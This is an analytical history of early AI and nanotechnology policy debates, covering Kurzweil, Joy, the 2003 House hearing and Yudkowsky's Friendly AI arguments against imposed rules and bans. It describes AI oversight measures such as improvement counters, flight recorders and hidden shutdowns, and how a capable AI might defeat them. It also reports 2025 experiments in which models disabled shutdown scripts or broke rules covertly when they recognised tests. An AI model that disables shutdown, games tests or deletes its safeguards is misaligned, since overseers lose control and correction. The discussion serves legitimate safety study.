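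The power an enforcer needs depends on what it has to look for. Inspectors had been visiting commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the late 1990s, and their visits had not turned the host countries into dictatorships. Searching for forbidden software would be more intrusive, and later writers examined at length whether anyone could trust a state that did it.

The technology could also help create a tyranny. Peterson listed totalitarian surveillance with nanoscale sensors among the abuses she feared most. Kurzweil himself warned that somebody might put trillions of undetectable devices into the water supply to monitor people's thoughts, or even control them. A fair comparison has to count the danger of oppression from developing the technology as well as from restricting it.

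### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could live with self-replicating threats. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers instead built what he called an "immune system". In 2000 Kurzweil estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He later stressed that the software industry had achieved this with no regulation and no certification of programmers.

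He expected readers to object that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case. Because viruses are not deadly, he argued, people release them more readily and defenders respond less urgently. Fewer people would create a lethal threat, and defenders would respond to it far more intensely.

This is a reasonable point about the usual case, but it has little bearing on the worst one. Suppose each serious attack has a 1 per cent chance of doing unrecoverable damage. The chance of surviving ten attacks is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about 37 per cent. Fewer attackers and better defences would both improve the odds, as Kurzweil said. But with computer viruses the chance of an unrecoverable attack was close to zero, so defenders could fail repeatedly and learn each time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most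 of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, and their owners recovered by restarting them and installing a patch.

By Kurzweil's own account, the defences developed largely in response to such failures. He told the committee that nobody had planned them as a whole, and that they grew through "incremental responses to each new challenge". He thought it was premature to build specific defences against nanotechnology, because engineers could not have protected computers from viruses before the first one existed. Waiting to build such defences is sensible only if people can survive the first serious attack.

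He did not think any single safeguard would last. A saboteur could alter a replicator in the broadcast architecture so that it kept its copying instructions and passed them on. Designers could give the replicator too little memory to hold all the instructions, but the saboteur could add more. Designers could also encrypt the instructions, but people had easily broken the protection on music files. Defenders would have to stay ahead in what he called "quite clearly a race". He thought they were ahead in software but was less confident about biology, because safety rules slowed the scientists developing treatments and would not slow a terrorist.

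The comparison with computer viruses fits AI worst of all, because the programmers who fight viruses are far more intelligent than the viruses, whereas a superhuman AI would be more intelligent than its opponents. Kurzweil conceded in *The Singularity Is Near* that no purely technical strategy would work against such a machine, for much the same reason that Vinge had doubted it could be confined. Kurzweil hoped that AI developed step by step in an open society with free markets would reflect widely held human values.

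### The Extropians list

Members of the Extropians list were often less polite. In February 2001 one of them quoted Joy's remark that humanity was on the cusp of "the further perfection of extreme evil" and wrote that Joy seemed to have "flipped his cork". Yudkowsky replied that Joy was perfectly right, since evil advances along with technology. He considered the threats Joy described "more or less real" but the remedies unworkable, and took the remedies as a sign of permanent future shock, or perhaps future panic. If aliens landed, he wrote, Joy would scream and run around in circles, while the Men in Black would ask to see their passports. Yudkowsky tried to cultivate the Men in Black's attitude. He didn't explain in the post why the remedies were unworkable, but he set out a case against banning AI later that year.

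In April the list had a new reason to criticize Joy, because Sun had just released JXTA, his system for helping programs on different computers find one another and communicate directly. Hal Finney, a programmer known for his work on encryption, pointed out in *Relinquish JXTA* (Finney, 2001) that researchers could use the system to develop nanotechnology and AI. He thought that if Joy were consistent, he would have built in some restraint, such as requiring users to approve a program by majority vote before a few of them could run it. Nobody would want to adopt a system with that rule, so Finney concluded that Joy had put his financial interest ahead of his philosophy. He asked for ideas for a prominent project that would expose Joy as a hypocrite by using JXTA for the research he feared.

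Samantha Atkins answered three days later that there was no contradiction, because a person can fear two technologies without opposing every tool that might contribute to them. She added that nobody can limit a compiler to code its maker approves of. She disagreed with Joy on many points, but thought attacks like this one made the list look like "unreasonable and uncaring utter technophiles".

Her defence clears Joy of hypocrisy but somewhat weakens his plan. If nobody can build restraint into general tools, the authorities have to watch what people do with them, and many on the list feared that kind of enforcement. Other transhumanists trusted government more. The sociologist James Hughes, for example, wanted democratic states to regulate the new technologies.

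### The congressional hearing of April 2003

The House Committee on Science held its hearing on 9 April 2003, while it was preparing a bill to fund nanotechnology research. In its briefing paper, the committee mentioned Joy's article and said that many experts dismissed his predictions as science fiction. Kurzweil and Peterson testified alongside Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Colvin doubted that self-replicating machines were feasible and wanted funding for research on whether tiny particles already in products such as sunscreen could harm people.

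Winner challenged the idea that the technology was inevitable. He wrote that promoters often say this about a change, which tells people who have only just heard of it that they have no legitimate say. He asked Congress to convene panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to question experts and offer advice. Such panels could have tested More's claim that people would never agree to give anything up, though only in one country.

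Winner also preferred technologies whose effects people could reverse, so he rejected the comparison with computer viruses. Viruses stay within computer systems, he said, while the products of nanotechnology could enter human bodies and the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that nobody proposed to release self-replicating machines into nature. His reply addressed responsible companies, but not people who might release such machines on purpose, as virus writers do with viruses.

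Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, turned the discussion to AI. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe". He noted that less than a decade had passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb and the need to control the spread of nuclear weapons. He asked how long some branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner hoped it would never happen, and asked why public money should help to create a successor to the human species. Kurzweil answered that people would enhance themselves, as patients with computers implanted in their brains were already doing.

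Sherman also mentioned the war in Iraq as an example of enforcement. American troops were entering central Baghdad that day, and he described the war as a "technology control project", meant to keep the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science. Investigators later found no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons that the US government had accused Iraq of hiding. A government that enforces a ban by war can be wrong about who is breaking it, and such mistakes are more likely when the forbidden work is easy to hide.

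Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas asked the committee to set aside 5 per cent of the research money for studying social and ethical effects. The committee voted this down, according to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Sherman called the vote shortsighted and said that this time "the Einsteins out there" owed the public more than six years' warning. However, the final law, which President George W. Bush signed that December, required officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity, though it placed no limits on such AI.

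## Why Friendly AI rejected laws built into the machine (2001)

A statute about AI applies to people, but programmers could also try to build laws into the machine itself. Vinge had doubted that this would work, because competition would favour machines without such restrictions. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would eventually remove any rule that conflicted with its goals. This objection applies even if every developer adopts the same rules.

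### Asimov's Three Laws and the problem of wording

Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. A robot must therefore refuse an order to attack a bystander but obey an order to destroy itself.

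In one of Asimov's stories, removing the First Law would make a robot's brain completely unstable. Yudkowsky called this idea a "pipe dream". He knew of no physical process that would make unfriendly thoughts impossible, and no human language makes it hard to form an unfriendly sentence. The proposals he encountered usually called for programmers to add a set of prohibitions to an AI's code. He expected legislators to require something similar, and this became part of his case against regulation.

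Much of the debate about such rules concerned their wording. In old stories, a man wishes for renewed youth and becomes an infant. Yudkowsky took another example from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a golem follows its orders so literally that it digs a ditch ten miles long. He thought people worried about these cases far too much. Someone who decides to cross the street does not pave it over by mistake, because the same mind forms the intention and interprets it. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to give an AI the understanding behind a wish, so they would not have to keep refining its wording.

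The wording of any rule that people do write down still matters. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard warned in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that machines would know very large numbers of people intimately and could manipulate society in ways humans would never understand. A robot might do this without breaking the First Law, unless "harm" covers much more than injury.

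### Why an added rule would not last

Yudkowsky's main argument would apply even to a perfectly worded rule. He expected an AI to choose its actions by predicting which would best fulfil its goals. A seed AI would judge each part of its own design the same way.

A self-improving AI would readily restore some parts of its design if they were removed. If a programmer replaced a fast sorting method with a slow one and deleted every record of the original, the AI would eventually put a fast one back, because speed helps it do whatever else it is trying to do. An added prohibition only stops the AI from taking actions that its goals favour, so the AI has a reason to delete it and no reason to restore it.

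Yudkowsky argued that a mature AI would treat a rule in its source code as evidence that a programmer once thought the rule was a good idea, so putting the rule there would give it no extra authority. Programmers could write a craving for ice cream into the AI's code, but this would work in the long run only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would have worked too.

The programmers could add a second rule to protect the first. They would then have to worry about any new line of thought that might lead the AI to question either rule, and might start to prefer a stupider machine. Yudkowsky called this predicament the "Adversarial Swamp" and summed up his argument as "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He argued that greater intelligence would make an AI with sound goals safer, but would make an AI more dangerous if it had reason to remove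 its rules.

He expected a Friendly AI to keep its goals for the same reason Gandhi did not choose to become evil. Gandhi was free to change his philosophy, but he cared about people, and becoming evil would have hurt them. Likewise, an AI that wants good outcomes for humans would predict that giving up this goal would lead to worse outcomes.

The same reasoning could protect Asimov's laws. If obeying them were the AI's highest goal, and not a restriction on some other goal, the AI would have no more reason to delete them than Gandhi had to become evil, even if it could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky's better objection to this version is that an AI that treated the programmers' first attempt as correct by definition would also defend their mistakes. He wanted it to treat their statements as evidence about what is Friendly, and to revise its conclusions as it learned more. This would let the AI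 correct bad rules, but the programmers would have to trust it not to change good ones by mistake.

### The adversarial attitude and unity of will

Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for the habit of treating an AI as an opponent that must be restrained by unbreakable rules. He thought people carried this habit over from dealing with other humans, who evolved in groups where individuals competed for status and resented those above them. An AI would not acquire resentment or selfishness unless something in its design or training produced them, so programmers who prepared for a slave revolt would be guarding against the wrong failure.

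However, an AI with a mistaken goal may resist correction even without resentment, simply because correction would prevent it from achieving that goal. Yudkowsky would reply that the programmers had already failed by that point, and that adding prohibitions would not protect them for long.

Yudkowsky instead proposed aiming for "unity of will", in which the programmers and the AI reach the same decisions because they share the same goals and neither favours itself. If John Doe says his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", Sally Smith will naturally take this as advice to look out for Sally Smith. Two people judging a third person's reliability don't have this problem, and should roughly agree if they have the same information. Yudkowsky thought an AI could judge itself as if it were a third person.

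This let him keep safeguards. A new and untested AI is likely to contain errors, and a Friendly AI that examined a similar machine would want precautions. It should therefore accept the same precautions for itself, even if they limited its power, provided they hampered an unFriendly AI much more than a Friendly one. Small disagreements with the programmers need not prevent this. The AI would value their cooperation, and both sides should come closer to agreeing on questions of fact as they learned more.

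The programmers would still have to find out whether the AI shared their goals or was only pretending to. Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which they would test its decisions after shutting down half its mind, feeding it false information or adding deliberate bugs. He also wanted a "flight recorder" that stored the AI's inputs where the AI could not alter them, so that investigators could reconstruct its earlier states. These measures might expose a mistake or a crude deception, but an AI that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

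### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky's most detailed safeguard was "controlled ascent", a temporary slowdown that would let the programmers catch up with an AI that was improving too fast. He was thinking partly of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own methods of discovery. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had treated a hard takeoff as a risk when Lenat switched it on. By contrast, scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project had calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

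The simplest version needs only a counter, which the program increases by one whenever it makes a discovery, creates a new method or successfully adjusts a setting. In Yudkowsky's example, a primitive system makes about 1,000 such improvements a day, so the programmers set an alarm to go off at 50,000 in 24 hours. The program checks the count after every improvement. Even an hourly check might be too late, because a two-gigahertz processor goes through about seven trillion cycles in an hour.

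A more useful version counts the improvements made since the programmers last confirmed that all was well. At the normal rate, the count would reach only 14,000 in two weeks, so they could take a holiday of that length. If the system made 10,000 improvements an hour, they would have to confirm at least every five hours to keep it running.

In a more mature AI, the limit would work through the AI's own goals:

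- Up to 50,000 unobserved improvements, the AI values further growth highly, at +1,000 in Yudkowsky's example.
- After 50,000, the value falls to −100. The AI stops doing things whose only purpose is long-term growth and calls the programmers. It stays awake and keeps the improvements it has already made.
- If growth continues past 51,000, the value falls to −10,000, and the AI halts until the programmers arrive.

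Yudkowsky did not derive these figures, but a simple calculation shows how growth could change from good to bad. Suppose a sound improvement is worth 1,000 and one that corrupts the AI's goals is worth −10,000. If the chance of corruption is p, the expected value is 1,000(1 − p) − 10,000p. This equals +1,000 when p is zero, −100 when p is 10 per cent, and −10,000 only when corruption is certain. An AI that had tried to stop at 50,000 and was still changing at 51,000 would have good reason to distrust itself, so the last figure is less extreme than it may seem. Yudkowsky also allowed for an innocent explanation, that some learning might continue automatically.

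The counter could miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements. Yudkowsky admitted this, but still thought every self-improving system should have one because it took so little effort to add.

Yudkowsky thought a shutdown hidden in the code would work only while the AI was too primitive to notice it. A more capable AI might wonder why it had lost eight hours, or why its self-improvement was switched off, and repair what looked like a fault. The AI therefore had to accept the reason for the limit, that too much growth without outside guidance might damage its Friendliness. It could then also report improvements that the counter had missed. For AIs at an intermediate stage, Yudkowsky allowed a hidden emergency shutdown when the counter reached 51,050, as long as the AI would later agree that its younger self had needed one.

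Controlled ascent is most useful for an AI whose goals are still mostly sound. It could stop such an AI before small errors accumulated, but it offers little protection against a capable AI that is already unFriendly. It also would not give humans a permanent veto. Yudkowsky doubted that any sound goal system could justify an endless delay, or a series of short delays that the AI attributed to a loss of nerve. An imposed law is meant to leave the final decision with humans, whereas under unity of will the AI would eventually share that decision or take it over.

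### Hall's conscience and Voss's criticism

A year before Yudkowsky's book, *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) also rejected special rules that would force robots to favour humans. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, expected machines smarter than their makers to find any loophole in such rules or reprogram themselves. He wanted programmers to give them a conscience based on an ethics that machines would value too. Drexler, who endorsed Yudkowsky's book, also strongly recommended Hall's paper, according to the Foresight Institute's *"Ethics for Machines" paper*.

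Hall compared moral codes to grammars. He thought people are born ready to learn a code, and that the codes evolved. Some rules went against people's immediate interests and common sense but helped their societies prosper, and those societies spread their rules to others. AIs left to themselves might develop consciences in the same way, but only after many of their societies had collapsed through fighting. Rather than wait for that, Hall wanted researchers to understand the human moral sense well enough to build it into machines, though he admitted almost nobody had begun the work.

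Hall expected intelligent machines to keep their consciences because they would see that morality is useful among nearly independent beings with limited knowledge. That is a good reason for a machine with many equals, but after a hard takeoff, a single machine far ahead of everyone else would need cooperation much less. The conscience Hall proposed also resembles the kind of rule that Yudkowsky distrusted, since it is meant to make its owner act against self-interest and common sense. Yudkowsky wanted an AI with no selfish interests for a conscience to overrule.

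The AI developer Peter Voss raised other objections in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. He complained that Hall confused description with prescription and never justified "group dynamism", the flourishing of a society, as the goal of ethics. This is a serious problem for a plan to persuade machines, because a history of how a moral code spread does not give a machine that can rewrite itself a reason to obey the code.

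Voss believed that people could derive morality by reason, and he accused Hall of neglecting the importance of high-level intelligence and consciousness. If Voss was right about reason, an AI's morals might improve along with its thinking, but only if minds that start with different goals would reach the same conclusions. In what amounts to a reply, Hall wrote that when people redesign their moral codes, they first change them to suit their own interests. He blamed such tinkering for some of the disasters of socialism.

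### Hanson's preference for shared law

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, later argued that this debate put too much weight on values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want, most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop that week were willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values.

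Hanson thought people should judge robots much as they would judge a country they had to move to. They would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy good things cheaply and feel safe from theft and violence, rather than one whose inhabitants were short and sickly or one chosen from a survey of moral opinions. While robots and humans had similar abilities, humans should want capable, law-abiding trading partners. Once robots were far more capable, humans would be like retired people living on their savings, and would mainly need robots to respect their property.

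In Hanson's view, robots and humans would share one legal system, which would last because robots also needed it to keep the peace among themselves. If humans owned only a thousandth of an economy that had grown a million times larger, they would still be a thousand times richer than before, while robots could gain only about 0.1 per cent by robbing them. Hanson could reasonably expect the robots to leave humans alone if doing otherwise would endanger the whole legal system.

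That condition may not hold. European colonists often honoured contracts with one another while taking land from the people who lived there. Robots might similarly exclude humans from their law without weakening it for themselves. One reader pointed out that a legal order also needs a way to keep power from concentrating, which would be especially hard if one AI became dominant, as in Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario.

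Another reader asked why designers who could make robots value obedience to the law could not give them other values as well. Hanson answered in the post that peace requires much less agreement than friendship does. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he added that fear of strangers had suited distant ancestors who could keep the peace only with people they knew, but that humans had since learned to live with very different people through trade, contracts, law and treaties.

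*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a LessWrong post, accepts Hanson's point about ordinary selfish differences but disputes his conclusion, arguing that trading with a rich economy is good but living in one whose main goal is to please you would be far better. Hanson's more modest goal might be easier to achieve. But a shared law protects humans only while the robots have reason to obey it, whereas an AI that cared about humans would protect them even if it had nothing to gain.

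### Experiments on current systems

Experiments in 2025 showed that trained AI systems often follow imposed rules but sometimes get round them. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. Some models disabled the script, in a few cases even when told to allow the shutdown. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert rule-breaking fell sharply but did not stop, and some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. None of these models rewrote its own code or goals, so the experiments did not test Yudkowsky's central prediction. They did show that an AI may break a rule long before it is able to remove it,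 if doing so helps it finish its task.

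## Yudkowsky's case against regulating or banning AI (2001)

In the last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky discussed laws and other policies for the people who build AI, and marked each policy with a plus or a minus sign. He gave a minus to regulation and relinquishment, and a plus to selective support, which means speeding up the technologies one prefers instead of trying to stop the ones one fears.

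Yudkowsky acknowledged the danger, noting that Nick Bostrom had ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven sudden disasters that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom called threats of this size existential risks. Yudkowsky worried that people who had just learned of one existential risk would run from it into a larger one. He wrote that society would never stand still or go back twenty years, so any workable policy had to choose among possible changes.

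### AI or nanotechnology first

Yudkowsky expected that if AI came late, nanotechnology would arrive first, with no AI to help manage it. He argued that success with Friendly AI would do much more to make nanotechnology safer than success with nanotechnology would do to make AI safer. Even an AI of roughly human ability could help, because it might work eagerly on defences against dangerous replicators and refuse to design weapons. He concluded that it was best to tackle Friendly AI first.

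The risk that nanotechnology will arrive before AI is a good reason to hurry only if nanotechnology is close. If assemblers are fifty years away and AI is twenty, delaying AI by a decade does not change which arrives first. Nobody has yet built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described, so a ten-year delay beginning in 2001 would not have let nanotechnology arrive first.

### Why he thought delay added risk

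His argument about computing power does not depend on nanotechnology. By his figures, a single chip in March 2001 performed about a billion operations a second, and chips doubled in power every couple of years. He thought the combined power of the world's networked computers was growing much faster, and mentioned a doubling time of nine months. Over ten years, doubling every two years multiplies computing power by 32, while doubling every nine months multiplies it by about 10,000.

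Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, and Yudkowsky thought this depended on the researchers. They would need deep insight to build one on a weak computer, but on a very powerful one they could use cruder methods such as directed evolution, in which a computer breeds many variants of a program and keeps the best. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line slowly descending towards a row of peaks, which represent the best projects of the day. Somebody builds AI when the line touches the highest peak.

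Yudkowsky expected faster computers to make AI easier to build, but not to make Friendliness easier in the same way, because Friendliness depends on design and depth of understanding. He wrote that anyone who could build an AI on an ordinary personal computer of 2001 would be "vastly smarter than I am", and he hoped that person would also know far more about Friendliness. As computers improved, less gifted people could build an AI without understanding how to make it safe, and eventually any good hacker might be able to build one. With one computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

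More computing power would also change the competition between projects. Yudkowsky predicted that, at moderate levels of computing power, even a rushed project would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on Friendliness, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. But if computing became so plentiful that evolution did most of the design work, Friendliness would take most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Humanity might then survive ten leading projects, he thought, but not a hundred. If each project had a 5 per cent chance of neglecting Friendliness, the chance that none did would be about 60 per cent with ten projects (0.95^10) and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred (0.95^100).

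Yudkowsky inferred that someone should create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough to run it. The inference has a gap, because twenty more years of thought may make Friendliness easier to achieve even if faster computers do not. Delay adds risk only if understanding of Friendliness grows too slowly to offset AI becoming easier to build. SIAI's own work suggested that the theory could advance without an AI to study. In an April 2001 email to the journalist Declan McCullagh, which Leitl (2001) forwarded to the Extropians list as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky said that the institute had no code and was begging for money to start writing some. It had nevertheless produced 740 kilobytes of text about Friendly AI.

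Yudkowsky rejected slowing the development of faster computers as a way to reduce the danger from AI, partly because nanotechnology might then come first and partly because he thought nobody could do it. Before believing anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing, he wanted to see them abolish nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case.

Yudkowsky also opposed slowing down at the last moment. In May 2001 Samantha Atkins told him that many people were uneasy about his Sysop Scenario, in which one Friendly AI acts as the operating system of the solar system and blocks acts of coercion. He replied that a deliberately slow Singularity would give programmers longer to work with an AI of nearly human ability, but that good design should make the extra time unnecessary. He argued that an unFriendly AI would refuse to slow down, and that if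 Friendly AIs agreed to wait, someone would eventually create an unFriendly one that did not. He also predicted that news of the project would leak and cause a panic, and that policymakers would put off a decision forever, saying "I'll do it tomorrow" each day.

Atkins had argued the previous October that a gradual and public approach was safer. She wrote that people with useful AI assistants would lose much of their fear, whereas a superhuman intelligence built in a basement and suddenly sprung on the world would provoke the greatest possible fear and discord. Yudkowsky's position on secrecy was awkward because he complained that a ban would push AI projects out of public view, but also wanted a well-prepared project to avoid a long public pause just when outsiders would have most reason to look at it.

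### Rules that a court could check

Yudkowsky expected a legislature to choose bad rules. Every compulsory feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Asimov's laws, and he thought people found such absolute language comforting. Lawmakers might even forbid features he considered essential, such as an AI's ability to revise its own goals, which would look like a loophole to someone trying to restrain a hostile machine.

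He also doubted that a government could enforce even good rules. An inspector could fairly easily check whether a replicator encrypted its blueprint, as Foresight recommended, and with more trouble could find out whether an AI used particular structures from *Creating Friendly AI*. But Yudkowsky saw no way to verify that the programmers and the AI had kept their "unity of will", or that the programmers had not deceived themselves when they explained their reasons to the AI.

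Yudkowsky compared such a law to one that requires programmers to write modular code, whose parts are largely self-contained and can be understood and changed separately. Programmers who understand modularity will try to write this way anyway and can learn to do it better. A law can only make the others write code that looks modular. Yudkowsky thought AI was especially prone to false resemblances. For example, developers had often boasted that a system used the same parallel architecture as the human brain, though an earthworm's brain used it too.

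Yudkowsky held that a court must be able to verify objectively that a developer has obeyed a good law, and that obedience must guarantee a Friendly AI. He did not believe anyone could write a law that met both conditions.

Few safety laws could meet the second condition. Building codes prevent many collapses even though an inspector can measure a beam but not the engineer's judgement. Inspectors could similarly check an AI for some of Yudkowsky's own safeguards, such as the improvement counter and the flight recorder. These safeguards would not make an AI Friendly, but they might stop a runaway program or help investigators understand one.

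Yudkowsky could reply that Congress would not stop at a counter. That is a political forecast, and the chapter contains little evidence for it. He wrote that fear of technology had prevailed over hard numbers in much clearer engineering questions, but did not name any. He told McCullagh there was "a good chance" that the government would interfere and spoil the Singularity. The forecast may have been right, but it is an argument against a particular legislature and its likely bill, and leaves open whether a better-informed legislature could do some good.

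Official rules might also freeze the theory of Friendliness while it was still immature. Yudkowsky expected to improve on his own book, and feared that political influence would replace the free exchange of ideas. His moral objection was that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as a principle as soon as somebody else says the same thing. He preferred informal pressure, in which researchers would use lists of design features, test problems and measurements to judge one another's projects, without treating any list as sufficient. Such pressure could influence only developers who care what other researchers think. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

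### The review board and the ablest researchers

Yudkowsky allowed that a review board of distinguished scientists might do some good, even if it understood Friendliness less well than the average researcher. It would only need to understand the subject better than the least competent of the leading projects, which it could then correct. But he asked how much chaos the board would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects, and why a committee would be able to solve the problem of Friendliness if it could not solve the problem of AI.

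One answer is that finding a mistake is often easier than producing a correct solution. A mathematician can spot a hole in a proof that she could never have written. The board may also do more good than Yudkowsky implied, because if a single unFriendly AI could kill everyone, the weakest of the leading projects matters more than the average one. Yudkowsky's own account of computing power implies that the board would become more useful over time, because as computers improve, more groups become able to build AI, and the chance that at least one of them knows less than the board rises.

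His preference for leaving researchers alone depends mainly on one premise, that the most advanced projects will have the brightest people and that the brightest people are the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He called this the "existing force" in favour of safety. It could fail in several ways:

- Money or luck might matter more than talent in deciding who leads. Yudkowsky listed this as an open question. If funding mattered more, he wrote, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.
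- Brilliant people might overlook the danger, as Douglas Lenat apparently did when he switched on Eurisko.
- Researchers might see the danger and still cut corners because a rival was close behind. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely to be worth their while, since Friendliness would add so little to the work, but that figure was a prediction from his own untested theory.

Regulation would do the most harm if the premise is true, because officials would be overruling the people best able to judge. If it is false, the leading researchers have no special claim to go unregulated, although officials might still be worse judges.

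### A ban without a "we"

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment made some sense for cloning and genetically modified food, whose opponents succeed if the technology stays rare. A strong enough backlash might keep cloning secret and expensive, even if a few laboratories practised it. But he expected AI and nanotechnology, which he called "catalytic" technologies, to transform everything else, so a ban on either would have to prevent anyone from ever developing it.

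Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies. More doubted that humanity would ever agree to this, and complained that Joy should describe the means authorities had used in the past, such as burning books and putting science under state control. Yudkowsky also doubted that humanity would agree, arguing that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other nations might ban AI. Computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had refused to join, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement, and finally it might emerge by accident.

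The Extropians had already had a small version of this argument in October 2000, when Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list who posted from the University of Munich, objected to SIAI's plans. Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, answered that "it isn't just us" and said that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis was only waiting for faster processing.

The steps in Yudkowsky's sequence could be years apart. Suppose that when a ban begins, an AI needs a computer that costs a billion dollars, which only a few governments and companies could afford. If the price of the same computing power halves every two years, the computer would cost about a million dollars after twenty years, and a faction might afford it. A lone hacker with a thousand dollars would have to wait forty years. If the price halves every nine months, the waits would be seven and a half and fifteen years. Better programs would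 shorten them further.

Yudkowsky wrote that banning the development of a technology makes sense only if a delay of "a few years" is worth having an outlaw state or faction develop it first. The delay could be much longer if every country able to build the first machines joined the ban, but there might be hardly any delay if even one stayed out. He therefore needed to show that one of these countries would refuse. Saying "we" hides the possibility of refusal, but pointing that out does not prove that nobody could negotiate a treaty.

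A failed ban would do harm. Researchers could no longer spread ideas about Friendly AI through universities, and public projects would disappear, along with the chance to put informal pressure on them. The lead would pass to people who were less likely to care about Friendliness. These harms depend on what the law forbids. A government could outlaw building self-improving AI and still let people publish papers on how to make it safe, as Yudkowsky was doing without any AI to test.

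He did not expect campaigners to make such distinctions. People who hear of a threat want to do something about it, he wrote, even if it makes matters worse, because acting relieves their tension. He thought they also "flinch away" from any chance of failure, so they would not plan for AI being developed despite their efforts. He could imagine a less damaging movement that demonised AI researchers instead of AIs and blamed careless researchers slightly more than others, but he thought this verged on fantasy. His account may describe many campaigners, but it is not an argument against someone who supports a ban and also funds research on Friendliness in case the ban fails.

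### Selective support

Yudkowsky wrote that the best way to change the order in which technologies arrive is almost always to pick the one you like and try to accelerate it. Campaigners for a law achieve little until they have enough political power to pass it, while people who support a technology can start to help at once, and each new supporter adds something. SIAI had launched its own Friendly AI project for this reason and was also trying to persuade other projects to make their AIs Friendly.

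Persuading other projects to adopt a design for Friendliness is the safer part of the plan, because a sound design reduces the danger whichever project wins. A new AI project, however, produces general knowledge about how to build AI, which careless rivals can use. It may also speed up the whole field, leaving less time to develop the theory of Friendliness.

People who agree to support technologies selectively may still choose different ones. In September 2000 Leitl wrote that relinquishment would not work for long, but that speeding some things up while inhibiting others might. He wanted mature uploads (human minds running on computers) to exist before AIs that programmers bred by evolution, which he wanted to hold back until then. If he accelerated uploading while Yudkowsky accelerated AI, both might arrive sooner but in the same order as before. Leitl's version also required someone to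 hold the evolved AIs back. Selective support alone does not stop a project that rejects the theory of Friendliness, and Yudkowsky had warned that one cheat among a hundred competitors could be fatal.

### The "Keeping AI at bay" thread

Yudkowsky had already put the policy chapter online when Leitl challenged his reasoning in the spring of 2001. On 30 April another member of the Extropians list described the programming tools he thought AI would need. Leitl answered that AI was too complex for humans to write by hand. He thought they might breed it on fast enough hardware, but his advice was simply "don't," because a real AI could consume the world and everyone on it.

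In the thread "Keeping AI at bay", Leitl wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted if they were big, fast and growing exponentially, with agendas of their own. He did not need to be certain of disaster, because any chance too large to neglect was enough. He thought Joy was right on this point, but he dismissed the word "relinquishment" and asked researchers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied that no course could remove existential risk entirely. He had explained in detail why slowing down would increase it, and he asked Leitl to explain in equal detail why it would not.

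The Australian writer Damien Broderick asked what being "ready" would mean. Leitl said it meant reducing human vulnerability, and described a race between AI and uploading. He thought uploading was harder, since programmers would have to imitate a brain at the level of its neurons, which would be slow and use a lot of power. Meanwhile, hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could use it. Somebody might breed an AI that suddenly exploited this idle capacity and escaped into the network. If people became uploads first and kept improving themselves, they would end up indistinguishable from AIs and have nothing to fear from them. Leitl called the plan "iffy", because the first people to upload might not wait for the rest.

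Leitl had now outlined why delay might reduce risk. He and Yudkowsky agreed about much of the danger, since both feared what evolution could do with abundant computing power. Yudkowsky wanted skilled designers to build an AI before anyone could evolve one. Leitl distrusted any independent superhuman AI, however carefully designed, so a quick success by SIAI would not have reassured him.

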